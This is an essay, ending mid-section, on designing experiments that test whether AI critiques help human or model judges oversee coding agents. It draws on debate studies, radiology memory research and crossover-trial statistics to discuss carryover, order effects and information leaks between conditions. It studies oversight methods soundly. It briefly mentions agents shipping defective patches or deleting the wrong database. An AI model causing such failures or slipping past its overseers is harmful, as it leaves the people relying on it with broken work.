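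A standard deviation of 8 points is realistic. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge arguments about short stories they had not read, and estimated how much the judges differed. Converted to percentage points, their estimates are standard deviations of roughly 5 points when judges heard two opposing debaters and 13 when they heard a single adviser. Only 19 people took part, so both figures are rough.

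More judges lower the floor. If the same 1,200 verdicts came from 60 people judging 20 episodes each, instead of 12 people judging 100 each, the standard error with separate groups would fall from 5.2 points to 3.2. Separate groups therefore suit online studies, which can recruit many people cheaply. *Confirmation bias* randomly assigned 192 participants, half of whom read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. If judges varied by 8 points, their differences would contribute a standard error of only 1.2 points with 96 people in each half. A team that needs experienced software engineers as judges will rarely have 96 of them.

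The other two designs also have a floor, 1.6 points in the example, because judges differ in how they respond to a critique. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) illustrates this in radiology, using data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. The goal was a new study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a radiologist separates diseased from healthy patients. If every radiologist read every case under both methods, six radiologists would need 170 cases and five would need 213. With three radiologists, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

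These calculations assume that the researchers want a result that holds for other judges too. If they care only about the particular five radiologists, Hillis and Schartz find that 126 cases are enough. Similarly, a team that plans to use one specific language model as its overseer doesn't need to generalize to other judges. That model can also start every judgment with an empty context, so same-judge pairing is the natural choice. Separate groups remain a problem even when the conclusion covers only particular judges. If the six people with critiques are better reviewers than the six without, that difference in skill still affects the comparison.

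### Precision against memory and habits

Same-judge pairing reduces the number of verdicts needed, and it reduces the number of judges by an even larger proportion. For the aorta study, Hillis and Schartz compared this design with one using separate groups of radiologists, with equal power and almost equal numbers of cases. Eight radiologists reading 134 cases under both methods would produce 2,144 readings. With separate groups, the study would need 20 radiologists and 2,700 readings.

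But at the second look a judge may remember the bug or repeat the earlier verdict. A swap removes second looks, and in the example it increases the variance by only 0.7. Since the expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, a bias of just 0.8 points from memory would cancel out the advantage of same-judge pairing. With the larger figure for fit, the threshold would be 1.4 points. Biases that small would be hard to detect, let alone rule out, so a swap is the better default for human judges.

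Even with a swap, judges can carry habits from one condition to the other. A judge who has just read 50 critiques may keep looking for the same kinds of fault when working unaided, which would make the critiques appear less helpful than they are. One who has come to rely on the critiques may read less carefully without them, which would make the critiques appear more helpful than they are. Judges who work under both conditions may also guess what the experiment is about, as Judd and colleagues point out. Using separate groups prevents all of this, provided the judges don't talk to each other.

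In the example with 12 judges, separate groups give a smaller expected squared error than a swap only if habits bias the result by more than 4.3 points. With 60 judges and the same number of verdicts, the threshold falls to 1.9 points. Separate groups therefore make sense when judges are plentiful and a condition teaches them something they can't set aside afterwards, such as a new procedure for checking the agent's steps. Separate groups are also less affected by judges leaving early, because general skill cancels in a swap only if each judge completes an equal share of both conditions.

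Even with different judges, one condition can still affect the other. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) analyses data from CADET II, a trial that tested whether one reader with computer-aided detection could match two readers without it. The researchers had some screens read under only one of the two arrangements, because readers might behave differently if they knew that someone would read the case again. A judge of agent episodes could likewise take less care if they know a colleague will check the same run, so a team should avoid telling its judges which episodes others will see.

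### What researchers have chosen

Michael and colleagues tested whether debate helps a person judge claims that they can't check directly. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story. In a debate, two people who had read the story each argued for a different answer, and both could reveal short quotations from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of the human debates and 74 percent of the human consultancies (p = 0.04).

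Each judge could work under both conditions but was allowed to judge only one question about any given story. A judge who had already heard arguments about the story would know part of the plot, even if the next question was different. For agent episodes, it may therefore not be enough to keep judges from seeing the same recording twice. Two runs on the same software issue share the codebase and the correct fix, so a judge who sees the first run already knows something about the second. A team using a swap should give each judge at most one run per task.

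The researchers were less careful about the timing of the two conditions. Debates began in February 2023, but they developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. The difference between 84 and 74 percent therefore combines the effect of debate with the effects of anything else that changed between spring and summer. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and partly checked for it with a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between judges. The difference remained barely significant (p = 0.0487).

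That check accounts for who judged each session but not for when they did it. By summer, the judges who had been there since February had months of practice with this kind of question, which might have made consultancy look better. But when the researchers began holding regular feedback sessions, the participants were experienced with human debates and still learning how to handle consultancies, which might have made consultancy look worse. Nobody can tell from the results which effect was larger. The researchers could have avoided this problem by running both conditions from the start and assigning judges at random within each week.

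The study also included debates and consultancies in which GPT-4 argued. These all came late in the project, so timing is less of a concern. Accuracy was 78 percent for debate and 80 percent for consultancy, with no detectable difference between them. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's weakness as a debater at the time, which is plausible because it quoted much less useful evidence than the people did. But this comparison can't show how much timing contributed to the difference in the human sessions.

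*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a larger experiment that controlled more carefully for timing. The researchers compared ten versions of a fact-checking task, one unaided and nine with different kinds of AI help, on the same 611 sentences. They divided online workers into ten separate groups. They already had unaided ratings of these sentences from an earlier round, but collected new ones because performance can change with practice, time of day and day of the week. They also spread workers from the earlier round evenly across the groups.

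Each condition had about 72 people, and each person rated around 36 sentences. If the standard deviation between judges were 8 points, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be at least 1.3 points. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people shown only search results and selected quotations were 73.3 percent accurate, significantly better than the unaided group. No other kind of help produced a significant improvement. Having every worker judge under all ten conditions would have required them to learn ten versions of the interface, and anyone who had seen the AI's verdicts in one version might have treated its quotations differently in the next.

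*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) also used separate groups, but with far fewer people. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond, and court staff in Los Angeles check requests for these rulings against a list of legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement and cites the relevant passage in the case file. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. The two groups then went to separate rooms, and neither knew what the other was doing.

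Each student reviewed 12 cases drawn at random from a shared pool of 168, with up to 10 minutes per case. The researchers compared the two groups' reviews case by case and scored them against labels from three trained annotators. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0 percent (p = 0.0001), and took 25.9 percent less time per requirement. The largest accuracy gains were on requirements that involved searching long documents. For example, accuracy rose from 78 to 88 percent on whether the file supported the date of the last payment and whether the claim was still within the legal time limit.

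Separate rooms were a sensible precaution. The assistant shows users where in a file to find the date of the last payment or the balance owed, so a student who had used it on six cases might have searched the next six more efficiently without it. If the students had swapped conditions, this would have reduced the assistant's apparent benefit.

But separate groups also leave differences between students in the result. Worledge and colleagues describe significance tests that compare cases, and they don't mention adjusting for who reviewed them. It is also unclear how many students produced the main result. The paper reports 204 reviews per group, which is what 17 students would produce at 12 cases each, but 66 students took part and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

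The accuracy gain would probably remain significant despite some variation between students. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 1.4 points. For the gain to lose significance, the standard deviation of students' underlying accuracy would have to be about 7 points with 17 students per group, or about 10 with 33. Unaided accuracy averaged about 88 percent, so a spread of 10 points would be surprisingly wide, but 7 is possible. The statistical evidence for the gain in speed is stronger, with a far smaller p-value, though students also differ in how fast they read. Testing the same students with and without the assistant would have removed differences in general skill and speed from both comparisons, but some students would then have worked unaided after learning from the assistant where to look.

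## What does a judge carry over from one judgment to the next?

Carryover is the effect of an earlier judgment or condition on a later judgment. Judges can carry over an earlier verdict, a bug they have already found, a colleague's opinion or a habit, such as looking in the part of a case file that an AI assistant once pointed them to. A delay between judgments weakens only some of these effects.

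### Second looks at the same episode

When judges see an episode for the second time, they may remember their earlier verdict and repeat it, which makes the two conditions look more alike than they are. Suppose a critique raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, but judges repeat their first verdict on a quarter of the episodes without thinking again. The measured gain would be 7.5 points instead of 10, whichever condition came first. The number of discordant episodes would also fall by a quarter, so the standard error would shrink and the biased result would look more precise than an unbiased one.

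A judge may instead remember an error. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018) describes how this happened to Haygood, a radiologist looking for lung nodules on chest X-rays in a colleague's experiment. On the second viewing of one X-ray, Haygood found two nodules and was about to move on, but then recognised the image, remembered three nodules, and kept looking until she found the third. That nodule counted as a find under the second viewing condition, although Haygood had already found it under the first.

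A judge can also carry over what they learned from an AI critique. Someone who judges an episode with a critique one week and without it the next may still remember which line of the patch the critique objected to, and then the second verdict is recorded as unaided even though the judge had help. Less carries over when the judge starts unaided, because they bring only their own earlier reading to the second judgment, and judging with a critique involves reading the episode anyway. The earlier reading still has some effect, because it gives the judge extra time with the episode, and a judge who has committed to a verdict may defend it against the critique.

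Balancing the two orders doesn't remove the bias, because more carries over in one direction than the other. Suppose a critique raises judges' accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, judges who have read it keep half that benefit when they return to the episode unaided, and nothing carries over in the other order. Judges who saw the critique first would be right 75 percent of the time unaided, so they would show a gain of 5 points, while judges who worked unaided first would show the full 10. With half the judges in each order, the average gain would be 7.5 points.

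Haygood and Evans consider balancing the order of conditions more important than a delay between them, because memory should then help one condition for some observers and the other condition for the rest. This is reasonable when the conditions are two monitors showing the same X-ray, since both display the same information about the patient. It is less reasonable when one condition includes a list of suspected bugs, which a judge could remember when later working without it.

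### Effects on other episodes

Judges who swap conditions never see an episode twice, but they can still carry habits learned from critiques to other episodes. If they find out after each verdict whether they were right, they can also learn which errors to look for. In same-judge pairing, this feedback also reveals the answer before the judge sees the episode again.

Critiques may also make a judge trust the agent less, so that the judge keeps rejecting more of its work even without critiques. A similar shift in attitude occurred in *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, where radiologists rated the quality of CT images produced by different algorithms and came to dislike one algorithm's images more as they worked through the cases.

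Fatigue and haste build up within a session. Haygood and Evans cite Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' reanalysis of six radiology studies. In the four studies that recorded the time spent on each case, readers sped up over the session. In sessions of 60 or 100 cases, readers also either missed more abnormalities towards the end or raised fewer false alarms, but neither change appeared in sessions of 27 or 50. If judges assess all their unaided episodes first and all the critiqued ones afterwards in one long sitting, this shift will look like an effect of the critique.

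The table summarises how a delay can affect each kind of carryover. The entries on habits, feedback and trust are inferences, because the radiology experiments mostly measured memory for images.

| What carries over | What a delay does | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the same episode | Weakens it | A different judge for each condition |
| Error found in the same episode | Weakens it, but slowly if the error was striking | A different judge for each condition |
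| Critique of the same episode | Weakens it, with the same exception | A different judge, or the unaided look first |
| Habits learned from critiques | Probably little | Training before the experiment, or separate groups |
| Feedback on earlier verdicts | Probably little | No feedback until the experiment ends |
| Changed trust in the agent | Uncertain | Separate groups |
| Fatigue | Removes it, given a night's rest | Short sessions with balanced orders |
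| Another judge's verdict | Does not keep it out | Hiding verdicts from other judges |

### How well radiologists recognise images

Most measurements of judges' memory come from radiology. In a typical experiment, radiologists look through one set of images and later look through a second set, in which half the images are repeated from the first and half are new. They then say which images they have seen before. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

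Haygood and Evans review a 2011 experiment on the "memory effect" by Ryan and colleagues, which many later studies cite. The radiologists first checked where the tip of a tube lay on each chest X-ray, and learned only later that they would have to recognise the images. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* (2013), Haygood, Liu and colleagues tested whether a warning makes a difference by telling 8 of their 13 radiologists about the memory test in advance. Those 8 did no better than the others.

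*Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (Evans, Marom and colleagues, 2016) compared radiologists' memory for chest X-rays with their memory for photographs of everyday scenes. It asked them to memorise 72 images, shown for three seconds each, and a second experiment tested memory both immediately and after several weeks. *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, showed readers follow-up X-rays of the repeated patients instead of the original images. Readers therefore had to recognise the patient, much as a judge might recognise a task from a second run.

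| Experiment | Readers | Images | Delay | Correctly sorted into old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 24 radiologists | Chest X-rays | 1 to 3 days | 67% |
| Haygood, Liu and colleagues | 13 radiologists | 40 chest X-rays | A few days | 61% |
| Fink and colleagues | 33 radiologists | 12 chest X-rays | Median 35 hours | 65% |
| Evans and colleagues, first experiment | 12 radiologists | 72 chest X-rays | None | 65% |
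| Evans and colleagues, first experiment | The same 12 | 72 everyday scenes | None | 85% |
| Evans and colleagues, second experiment | 11 radiologists | 72 X-rays of bones and joints | None | 72% |
| Evans and colleagues, second experiment | The same 11 | 72 X-rays of bones and joints | 27 to 68 days | 50% |

Radiologists recognise chest X-rays only a little better than chance, even immediately after seeing them. Evans and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because the images are so alike. Recognition improved when the X-rays showed a mixture of knees, spines, skulls and wrists. Recognition of photographs was much worse when they all showed forests, with 67 percent correct immediately and 53 percent after the delay. Expertise also helped, but less than variety. Radiologists scored 65 percent on the chest X-rays, and people without medical training scored 55 percent.

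An accuracy of 65 percent still includes many real recognitions. Fink and colleagues' readers recognised half of the repeated patients, but also claimed to remember 20 percent of the new ones. They could correctly give the patient's made-up name or place in the original sequence for only 5 of 396 examinations.

Pathologists may remember more. *Validation of digital microscopy* (Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021), a review of studies that compare microscopes with screens, cites an experiment by Campbell and colleagues in which pathologists recalled 40 percent of 120 slides after two weeks and 31 percent after four. Bertram and colleagues don't report how often the pathologists claimed to remember slides they hadn't seen, so these figures may overstate true recognition. But pathologists probably spend far longer than three seconds on a slide when making a diagnosis, and Haygood and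 Evans note that people remember images better the longer they look at them.

### Recognising a case without changing the verdict

A judge who recognises an episode may still assess it afresh. The memory biases the experiment only if it changes the verdict, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

*Consistency of response and image recognition pulmonary nodules* (2014) appears to use the same 13 radiologists as the experiment on forewarning. It tests whether they interpreted an X-ray more consistently if they recognised it at the second viewing. Only one of six analyses gave a significant result (p = 0.04), which could easily happen by chance in that many attempts. Ryan and colleagues' data showed no such link either. If anything, interpretations were slightly more consistent for images that the radiologists didn't recognise.

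A judge may recognise almost none of the cases they judged years earlier. Haygood and Evans describe an experiment by Hardesty and colleagues in which four radiologists read mammograms that included some they had interpreted two or three years earlier. Only one correctly recognised a case, and that radiologist then gave a different opinion on it.

An accident in another experiment suggests that memory can affect verdicts without the judge noticing. Haygood and Evans report Kallergi's account of it. Kallergi had two readers interpret whole-body scans of patients with thyroid cancer, and planned to have them read the scans again later with high-resolution images of the head and neck added. While Kallergi was away, the readers did the second reading within two days. They insisted they hadn't remembered the cases, but Kallergi persuaded them to wait a month and repeat the second reading. The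 first two readings gave similar results, and both differed significantly from the third.

The second and third readings used the same images, so the delay is the most likely reason for the difference. If Kallergi had accepted the second reading, the high-resolution images would have seemed to add little. The evidence is weak because there were only two readers and practice might also have changed the third reading. But it shows a limitation of the recognition experiments, which rely on what people say they remember and so can't detect an influence people are unaware of. Haygood and Evans consider the practical effect of memory on verdicts unsettled.

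### How long researchers wait

*Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 experiments from two radiology journals and found 68 in which memory could have affected the results. In 15 of these, every reader saw at least one condition at the same point in the order, so any benefit from memory always favored the same condition. Another 12 reports didn't explain the order. Among experiments with a reported delay between conditions, most delays were between one day and two months, the median was 14 days, and the longest was two years. Six experiments had no delay, and 16 reports didn't include this information. The review found no significant change over four decades in how researchers ordered the conditions.

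More recent experiments vary just as much. In *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, five emergency physicians read the same images on three monitors at one-week intervals, with the images shuffled and the order of the monitors balanced. The justification given for the week is that similar studies have used similar delays. The College of American Pathologists (2021) recommends waiting at least two weeks between viewing glass slides and their digital copies, to reduce recall. By Campbell and colleagues' figures, pathologists would still remember up to 40 percent of the slides after two weeks. *Digital pathology for reporting histopathology samples, including cancer screening samples* (2024) reports a comparison of 2,024 cases, with a six-week gap and the order assigned at random.

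Joyce, Kassar and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing light to the reading room*, waited more than six months before four neuroradiologists read 42 head scans a second time. To justify the delay, they cite the 2011 experiment, which shows that some memory remains after one to three days but can't show how long it takes to disappear. The long delay made memory less of a concern, but all four readers worked in a bright room first and a dark room second, so anything else that changed over those months would have looked like an effect of the lighting.

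Haygood and Evans advise that a delay of three or four weeks is probably adequate and that more than seven is probably unnecessary. The upper figure comes from Evans and colleagues' second experiment, in which recognition had fallen to chance after an average of 50 days. They didn't test any delay between zero and 27 days, so the lower figure relies on general research showing that most forgetting happens in the first month. Campbell and colleagues found that pathologists recalled 31 percent of slides after four weeks, which suggests that a month may not be enough for every kind of material.

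The gap between judgments can also be too long. Bertram and colleagues point out that a pathologist's diagnostic criteria may change during a very long gap. Judges of coding agents could change their criteria faster, since they may spend those months using newer agents and learning how they fail. Balancing the order of the conditions prevents such a change from favouring one condition on average, but the two verdicts on each episode will be less correlated, so pairing will add less precision.

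### Memory for agent episodes

Unlike a chest X-ray, an agent episode is a story, with a goal, a series of steps and an ending. A study by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *From Review to Reuse*, provides some evidence of how much a judge takes away from one. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed runs, such as one in which an agent screened three CVs for a job and recorded its assessments in a spreadsheet. In one condition, participants saw a chat window with a list of the agent's progress and its final output. In the other, they could also open a graph of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

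After deciding whether the agent had succeeded, participants described what it had done. They named 94 percent of its major steps when they had the graph and 78 percent when they didn't, and 84 and 66 percent of the tools it had used. They answered straight after the review, so the results show what they had understood, not what they would remember a week later. The tasks were also fairly short. Wu and colleagues modelled them on workflows whose longest path had between five and ten steps.

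No one appears to have measured how well judges remember agent episodes after a delay, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Several findings from radiology suggest that judges would recognise an episode much more easily than an X-ray. People remember images better when the set is varied, and a collection of episodes might include a Django patch, a flight booking and a comparison of aquarium tickets. Haygood and Evans add that people remember material better when they can label it or connect it to something they know, and every episode's task gives it a label. Judges also spend many minutes on each episode, compared with three seconds per image in Evans and colleagues' experiments.

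However, a judge may recognise a task without remembering the bug. They may recall that an agent edited a database lookup but forget that its check wrongly accepted the number 1. If all the episodes are patches to the same codebase, they may be hard to tell apart in memory, as chest X-rays are. But a seven-week gap that was enough for X-rays seen for three seconds may not be enough for a transcript studied for half an hour.

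Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that the amount of carryover may depend on the condition. If people understand more of an episode with one display than with another, they will probably remember more of it when they judge it again. Seeing the better display first would then improve their judgments with the worse one, and the experiment would understate the difference between the two. Wu and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant different tasks in the two conditions.

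Some of the remedies from radiology work for agent episodes too. A team can shuffle the episodes before the second look, because recognising one can prompt a judge to recognise the one that followed it. The team can use more episodes so that each one stands out less. Haygood and Evans also suggest leaving out images with striking abnormalities, but leaving out striking episodes would be a mistake in many oversight experiments. A run in which the agent deleted the wrong database may be the sort of failure that an overseer needs to catch.

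A team that uses second looks can measure how much its judges remember. After each second verdict, it can ask whether the judge had seen the episode before, what they remember being wrong with it and what they decided the first time. Some of the episodes should be new, to show how often judges claim to remember an episode they haven't seen. Fink and colleagues' readers did this for one new patient in five. To detect influences that judges don't notice, the team can have some judges repeat episodes under the same condition after two days and others after two months. If second verdicts match the first more often after two days than after two months, memory is probably part of the reason.

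### Seeing another judge's verdict

Using a different judge for each condition prevents anyone from judging the same episode twice, but one judge's opinion can still influence another's. If an unaided judge sees that a colleague with the critique has rejected a patch, the unaided condition also benefits from the critique. A delay doesn't prevent this, because the colleague's verdict will still be visible later.

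In breast cancer screening in England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, while at others the software replaces it with the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres.

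Among women attending their first screening, second readers agreed with the first reader's decision to recall 74.7 percent of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8 percent when they couldn't. When the first reader had decided against a recall, second readers recalled about 2.3 percent of the women whether or not they could see the decision. Seeing the first reader's decision seems to have influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall.

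This was not a randomised experiment. Of the 43 centres, 14 hid the first decision, 23 showed it and only 6 did some of each. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, 5.09 percent against 5.35. Blinding the second reader can't have caused that gap, since the first reader had already decided, so other differences between the centres must explain at least some of it. They may also explain part of the five-point difference in agreement.

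Seeing a colleague's all-clear might influence judges of agent episodes more than it influences second readers in breast screening. Those readers recall very few women whom the first reader has cleared, so seeing the all-clear can't reduce that number by much. But two-thirds of Guo and colleagues' patches were defective, so a colleague's approval could discourage a judge from looking for faults that are quite likely to be there.

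Judges may learn each other's verdicts even if the judging software hides them. Cooper and colleagues note that second readers could find the first decision in the paper notes, although they rarely had time to look. Judges of coding agents may share a chat channel or an issue tracker, where a comment about a bad patch would also reveal a verdict. A team should keep discussion of the episodes out of such places until everyone has finished judging.

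### Resetting a model judge

A model judge that starts each verdict with an empty context needs no delay between verdicts, and the order of the conditions shouldn't matter. But a team can accidentally leave earlier material in the context. If the team puts several episodes into one prompt to save money, the model may judge the tenth differently because of the first nine. If the team runs both conditions in a single conversation, the context for the second verdict will include the critique and the model's first verdict.

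The prompt can also carry information between conditions, even when every conversation is new. Suppose a researcher reads the critiques, notices that the agent often mishandles unusual inputs, and adds a line about such inputs to the prompt shared by both conditions. The unaided judge now benefits from the critiques without seeing them. Worked examples in the prompt leak information more directly if they come from the episodes in the experiment. The team can avoid both problems by developing the prompt on other episodes and leaving it unchanged once the experiment starts.

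Stored notes are harder to spot. Wu and colleagues describe systems that turn an agent's past runs into reusable workflows for later tasks, including one that learns from both successful and failed runs. Those systems help agents carry out tasks, but a judge with the same kind of memory could save a note from a critique and retrieve it later when judging unaided. The note might be a reminder to test whether a patch accepts the number 1. Starting a new conversation wouldn't remove it, because it is stored outside the conversation. The team would have to turn the memory off or restore it from the same saved copy before every verdict.

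Training has a more lasting effect. If a team fine-tunes a model on verdicts it gave when it had critiques and then tests it without critiques, the model may have learned what to look for, as a person would. The team should use the same version of the model in both conditions, and any tuning should use episodes from outside the experiment.

The team can check for leaks by running the unaided condition on a sample of episodes before and after the critique condition. It should compare overall accuracy instead of individual verdicts, since model judges often give different verdicts on the same episode even when nothing has changed. A clear rise in unaided accuracy would suggest that something from the critiques has reached the judge, unless the provider has updated the model in the meantime.

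## How do crossover designs from clinical trials handle order and carryover?

A crossover trial deals with order by giving half the patients the treatments in one order and half in the other. Any change over time that affects everyone then cancels out of the comparison. Carryover cancels only if it is equal for both treatments. When it isn't, no later analysis reliably corrects the result, so clinical statisticians advise researchers to design the trial to prevent carryover. Oversight researchers can borrow most of these methods, and they can also have several judges assess the same episode, an option drug trials lack.

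### The AB/BA trial

The simplest crossover trial is called AB/BA, after its two sequences. In an oversight experiment, each judge-episode pair corresponds to a patient, and the two periods are the judge's first and second looks at the episode. As before, condition A is unaided and condition B adds an AI critique. Unlike a patient, who can follow only one sequence, a judge can follow AB for some episodes and BA for others.

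### Why the period effect cancels

Judges may do better at second looks because they have had practice, or worse because they are tired. Let α be their accuracy at an unaided first look, Δ the true gain from the critique, and β the period effect, which is the change between first and second looks that has nothing to do with the condition. If nothing carries over, the expected accuracies are

| Sequence | First look | Second look | Second look minus first |
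|---|---|---|---|
| AB | α | α + Δ + β | Δ + β |
| BA | α + Δ | α + β | −Δ + β |

The period effect has the same sign in both rows of the last column, while the gain has opposite signs. Subtracting the second row from the first therefore removes β and leaves 2Δ, so the estimator is half the difference between the two sequences' average changes:

estimated gain = [(Δ + β) − (−Δ + β)] / 2 = Δ

Suppose judges are right 70 percent of the time unaided (A) and 80 percent with a critique (B), and practice adds 4 points at the second look. Accuracy in sequence AB rises from 70 to 84 percent, a change of +14 points. In sequence BA it falls from 80 to 74 percent, a change of −6 points. Half the difference between these two changes is 10 points, which is the true gain from the critique.

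A simpler analysis subtracts each pair's score under A from its score under B, ignores the order, and averages the results. This is a paired t-test. In the example, the average is 14 points in sequence AB and 6 in sequence BA, so it comes to 10 only if the two sequences are the same size. In general,

paired t-test estimate = Δ + β × (n_AB − n_BA) / (n_AB + n_BA)

where n_AB and n_BA are the numbers of judge-episode pairs in each sequence. If 70 pairs followed AB and only 30 followed BA, the estimate would be 11.6 points. Sequences can end up unequal even in a well-planned experiment, for example because judges drop out before their second session.

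The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* shows this with a trial of a drug for bed-wetting. Seventeen children took the drug for two weeks and then a placebo for two weeks, while twelve took the placebo first. The crossover estimator gives a gain of 2.04 dry nights per fortnight, and the paired t-test gives 2.17. The t-test makes the drug look slightly better than it was because the children had about 0.8 fewer dry nights in the second period regardless of treatment, and more of them took the drug in the first period.

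Unequal numbers of records per sequence can also distort the standard error. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) duplicated records from one sequence of a survey experiment so that it had twice as many as the other. A plain paired analysis then shifted the estimate by about 3 percent and understated its standard error by about 5 percent.

Ignoring the period does little harm when equal numbers of participants receive the treatments in each order. In *Cross-over trials*, Bland analyses an experiment in which 86 volunteers took a test of mental fatigue after a homeopathic preparation and again after a placebo, with 43 in each order. They scored about two points higher the second time. Two people didn't return for the second test, so the groups were almost equal, and ignoring the period changed the estimated effect only from 1.1 points to 1.0. Bland still recommends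 the crossover estimator, which adjusts for the period, because using it has no disadvantage.

McNemar's test has the same weakness as the paired t-test, because it pools the discordant results from both orders. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), a reporting guideline for crossover trials, instead names the Mainland-Gart test for yes/no outcomes. This test also uses only discordant pairs, but it compares the share favouring the second look between the two sequences. Practice raises that share in both sequences, while a helpful critique raises it in AB, where the critique comes second, and lowers it in BA.

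### How carryover biases the estimate

Now let λ_A be the effect on the second look of having first judged the episode unaided, and λ_B the effect of having first judged it with the critique. Both appear only at the second look. The change in sequence AB becomes Δ + β + λ_A, and the change in sequence BA becomes −Δ + β + λ_B. The same estimator now gives

estimated gain = Δ − (λ_B − λ_A) / 2

The estimate is therefore wrong by half the difference between the two carryovers. The table illustrates this for a true gain of 10 points and no period effect.

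| Carryover | AB, first look (unaided) | AB, second look (critique) | BA, first look (critique) | BA, second look (unaided) | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 5 points after either condition | 70 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 10 |
| 2 points after unaided, 8 after critique | 70 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 7 |
| None after unaided, −4 after critique | 70 | 80 | 80 | 66 | 12 |

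Equal carryover does not bias the comparison because, like a period effect, it raises every second look by the same amount and cancels out. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, part of an online statistics course, likewise attributes the bias to differential carryover rather than to carryover itself. Liu and Zhang add that the carryovers need to be equal only on average, so individual judges can differ.

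In the third row, judges' memory of the critique makes it look 3 points less useful than it is. The crossover estimate is 7 points, the average of the full 10-point gain on first looks (from 70 to 80 percent) and the 4-point gain on second looks (from 78 to 82 percent).

The last row shows the opposite error, from judges who have come to rely on critiques. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, distinguish these two cases because they lead to different mistakes. Carryover that shrinks the estimate makes a real benefit harder to detect, but only carryover that inflates it can produce a false claim of benefit, even when the treatment has no effect.

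Bland describes a drug trial in which the first kind of carryover probably occurred. Twenty patients with Raynaud's phenomenon, which causes attacks of poor circulation in the fingers, took the drug nicardipine for two weeks and a placebo for two weeks. Patients who started on the placebo averaged 34.3 attacks on it and then 22.3 on the drug. Those who started on the drug averaged 24.0 attacks on it and then 25.0 on the placebo, as though the drug were still working. The crossover estimate is a reduction of 6.5 attacks, compared with 10.3 from the first period alone. But with ten patients in each sequence, chance could also have produced this pattern.

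### Grizzle's test and Freeman's objection

In 1965 Grizzle proposed what became known as the two-stage procedure for deciding whether to use the second period's data. Researchers first test for differential carryover. If they detect none, they use the crossover estimator. Otherwise, they compare the two groups of patients on the first period alone, as in an ordinary trial.

The carryover test adds each patient's two outcomes and compares the average total between the two sequences. Every patient receives both treatments and goes through both periods, so Δ and β contribute equally to both averages, and the expected difference is λ_B − λ_A.

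This test rarely detects carryover, because differences between patients don't cancel out of the totals as they do when researchers subtract one outcome from the other. Statisticians usually ran it at the 10 percent level to compensate, but this doesn't help much. Suppose a team has 100 judge-episode pairs, each with a different episode, and the two verdicts in a pair have a correlation of 0.5. If carryover is 2 points after unaided judgment and 8 after a critique, the true difference is 6 points, but the standard error of the estimate is about 14. The test would be significant about 13 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if there were no carryover. To detect the difference 80 percent of the time, the team would need about 3,500 pairs.

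In the nicardipine trial, the test for carryover gave a p-value of 0.55, but a nonsignificant result does not rule out carryover. Liu and Zhang showed this with the survey experiment by adding artificial carryover to the data. They subtracted 0.2 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answers of one sequence, and the test still found no significant carryover.

Freeman showed in 1989 that the two-stage procedure also goes wrong when the test finds carryover. Senn (2020) illustrates this in *Testing Times* with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the treatments had identical effects and nothing carried over. At the 5 percent level, about 50 trials should have shown a significant difference between treatments by chance. The crossover analysis found a significant difference in 50 trials, the first period alone in 53, and the two-stage procedure in 91.

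The excess came from the 99 trials in which the carryover test was significant. The procedure switched those trials to the first-period analysis, and 48 of them showed a significant treatment effect, a false positive rate of nearly 50 percent.

This happens because a significant carryover test often means that one group of patients was healthier to begin with. If the judge-episode pairs in sequence BA happen to contain easier episodes, their totals will be higher, which can make the test significant even without carryover. The procedure then discards the second looks and compares easier episodes judged with a critique against harder episodes judged unaided. This imbalance would not have biased the crossover estimator, because each episode's difficulty cancels when the team subtracts one look from the other. In Senn's simulation, the correlation between the carryover test and the first-period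 test was 0.92.

Liu and Zhang reach a similar conclusion about confidence intervals. If researchers use both periods only after a nonsignificant carryover test, their intervals usually contain the true effect less often than the stated confidence level. When there is no differential carryover, this shortfall occurs exactly when using both periods is more precise than using the first alone, and that added precision is the usual reason for running a crossover trial.

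The procedure had become routine by then. Senn recalls that when he joined a pharmaceutical company in 1987, its programmers had written software that ran all three tests and returned a single p-value. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, reports that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

### Prevention and a fixed analysis

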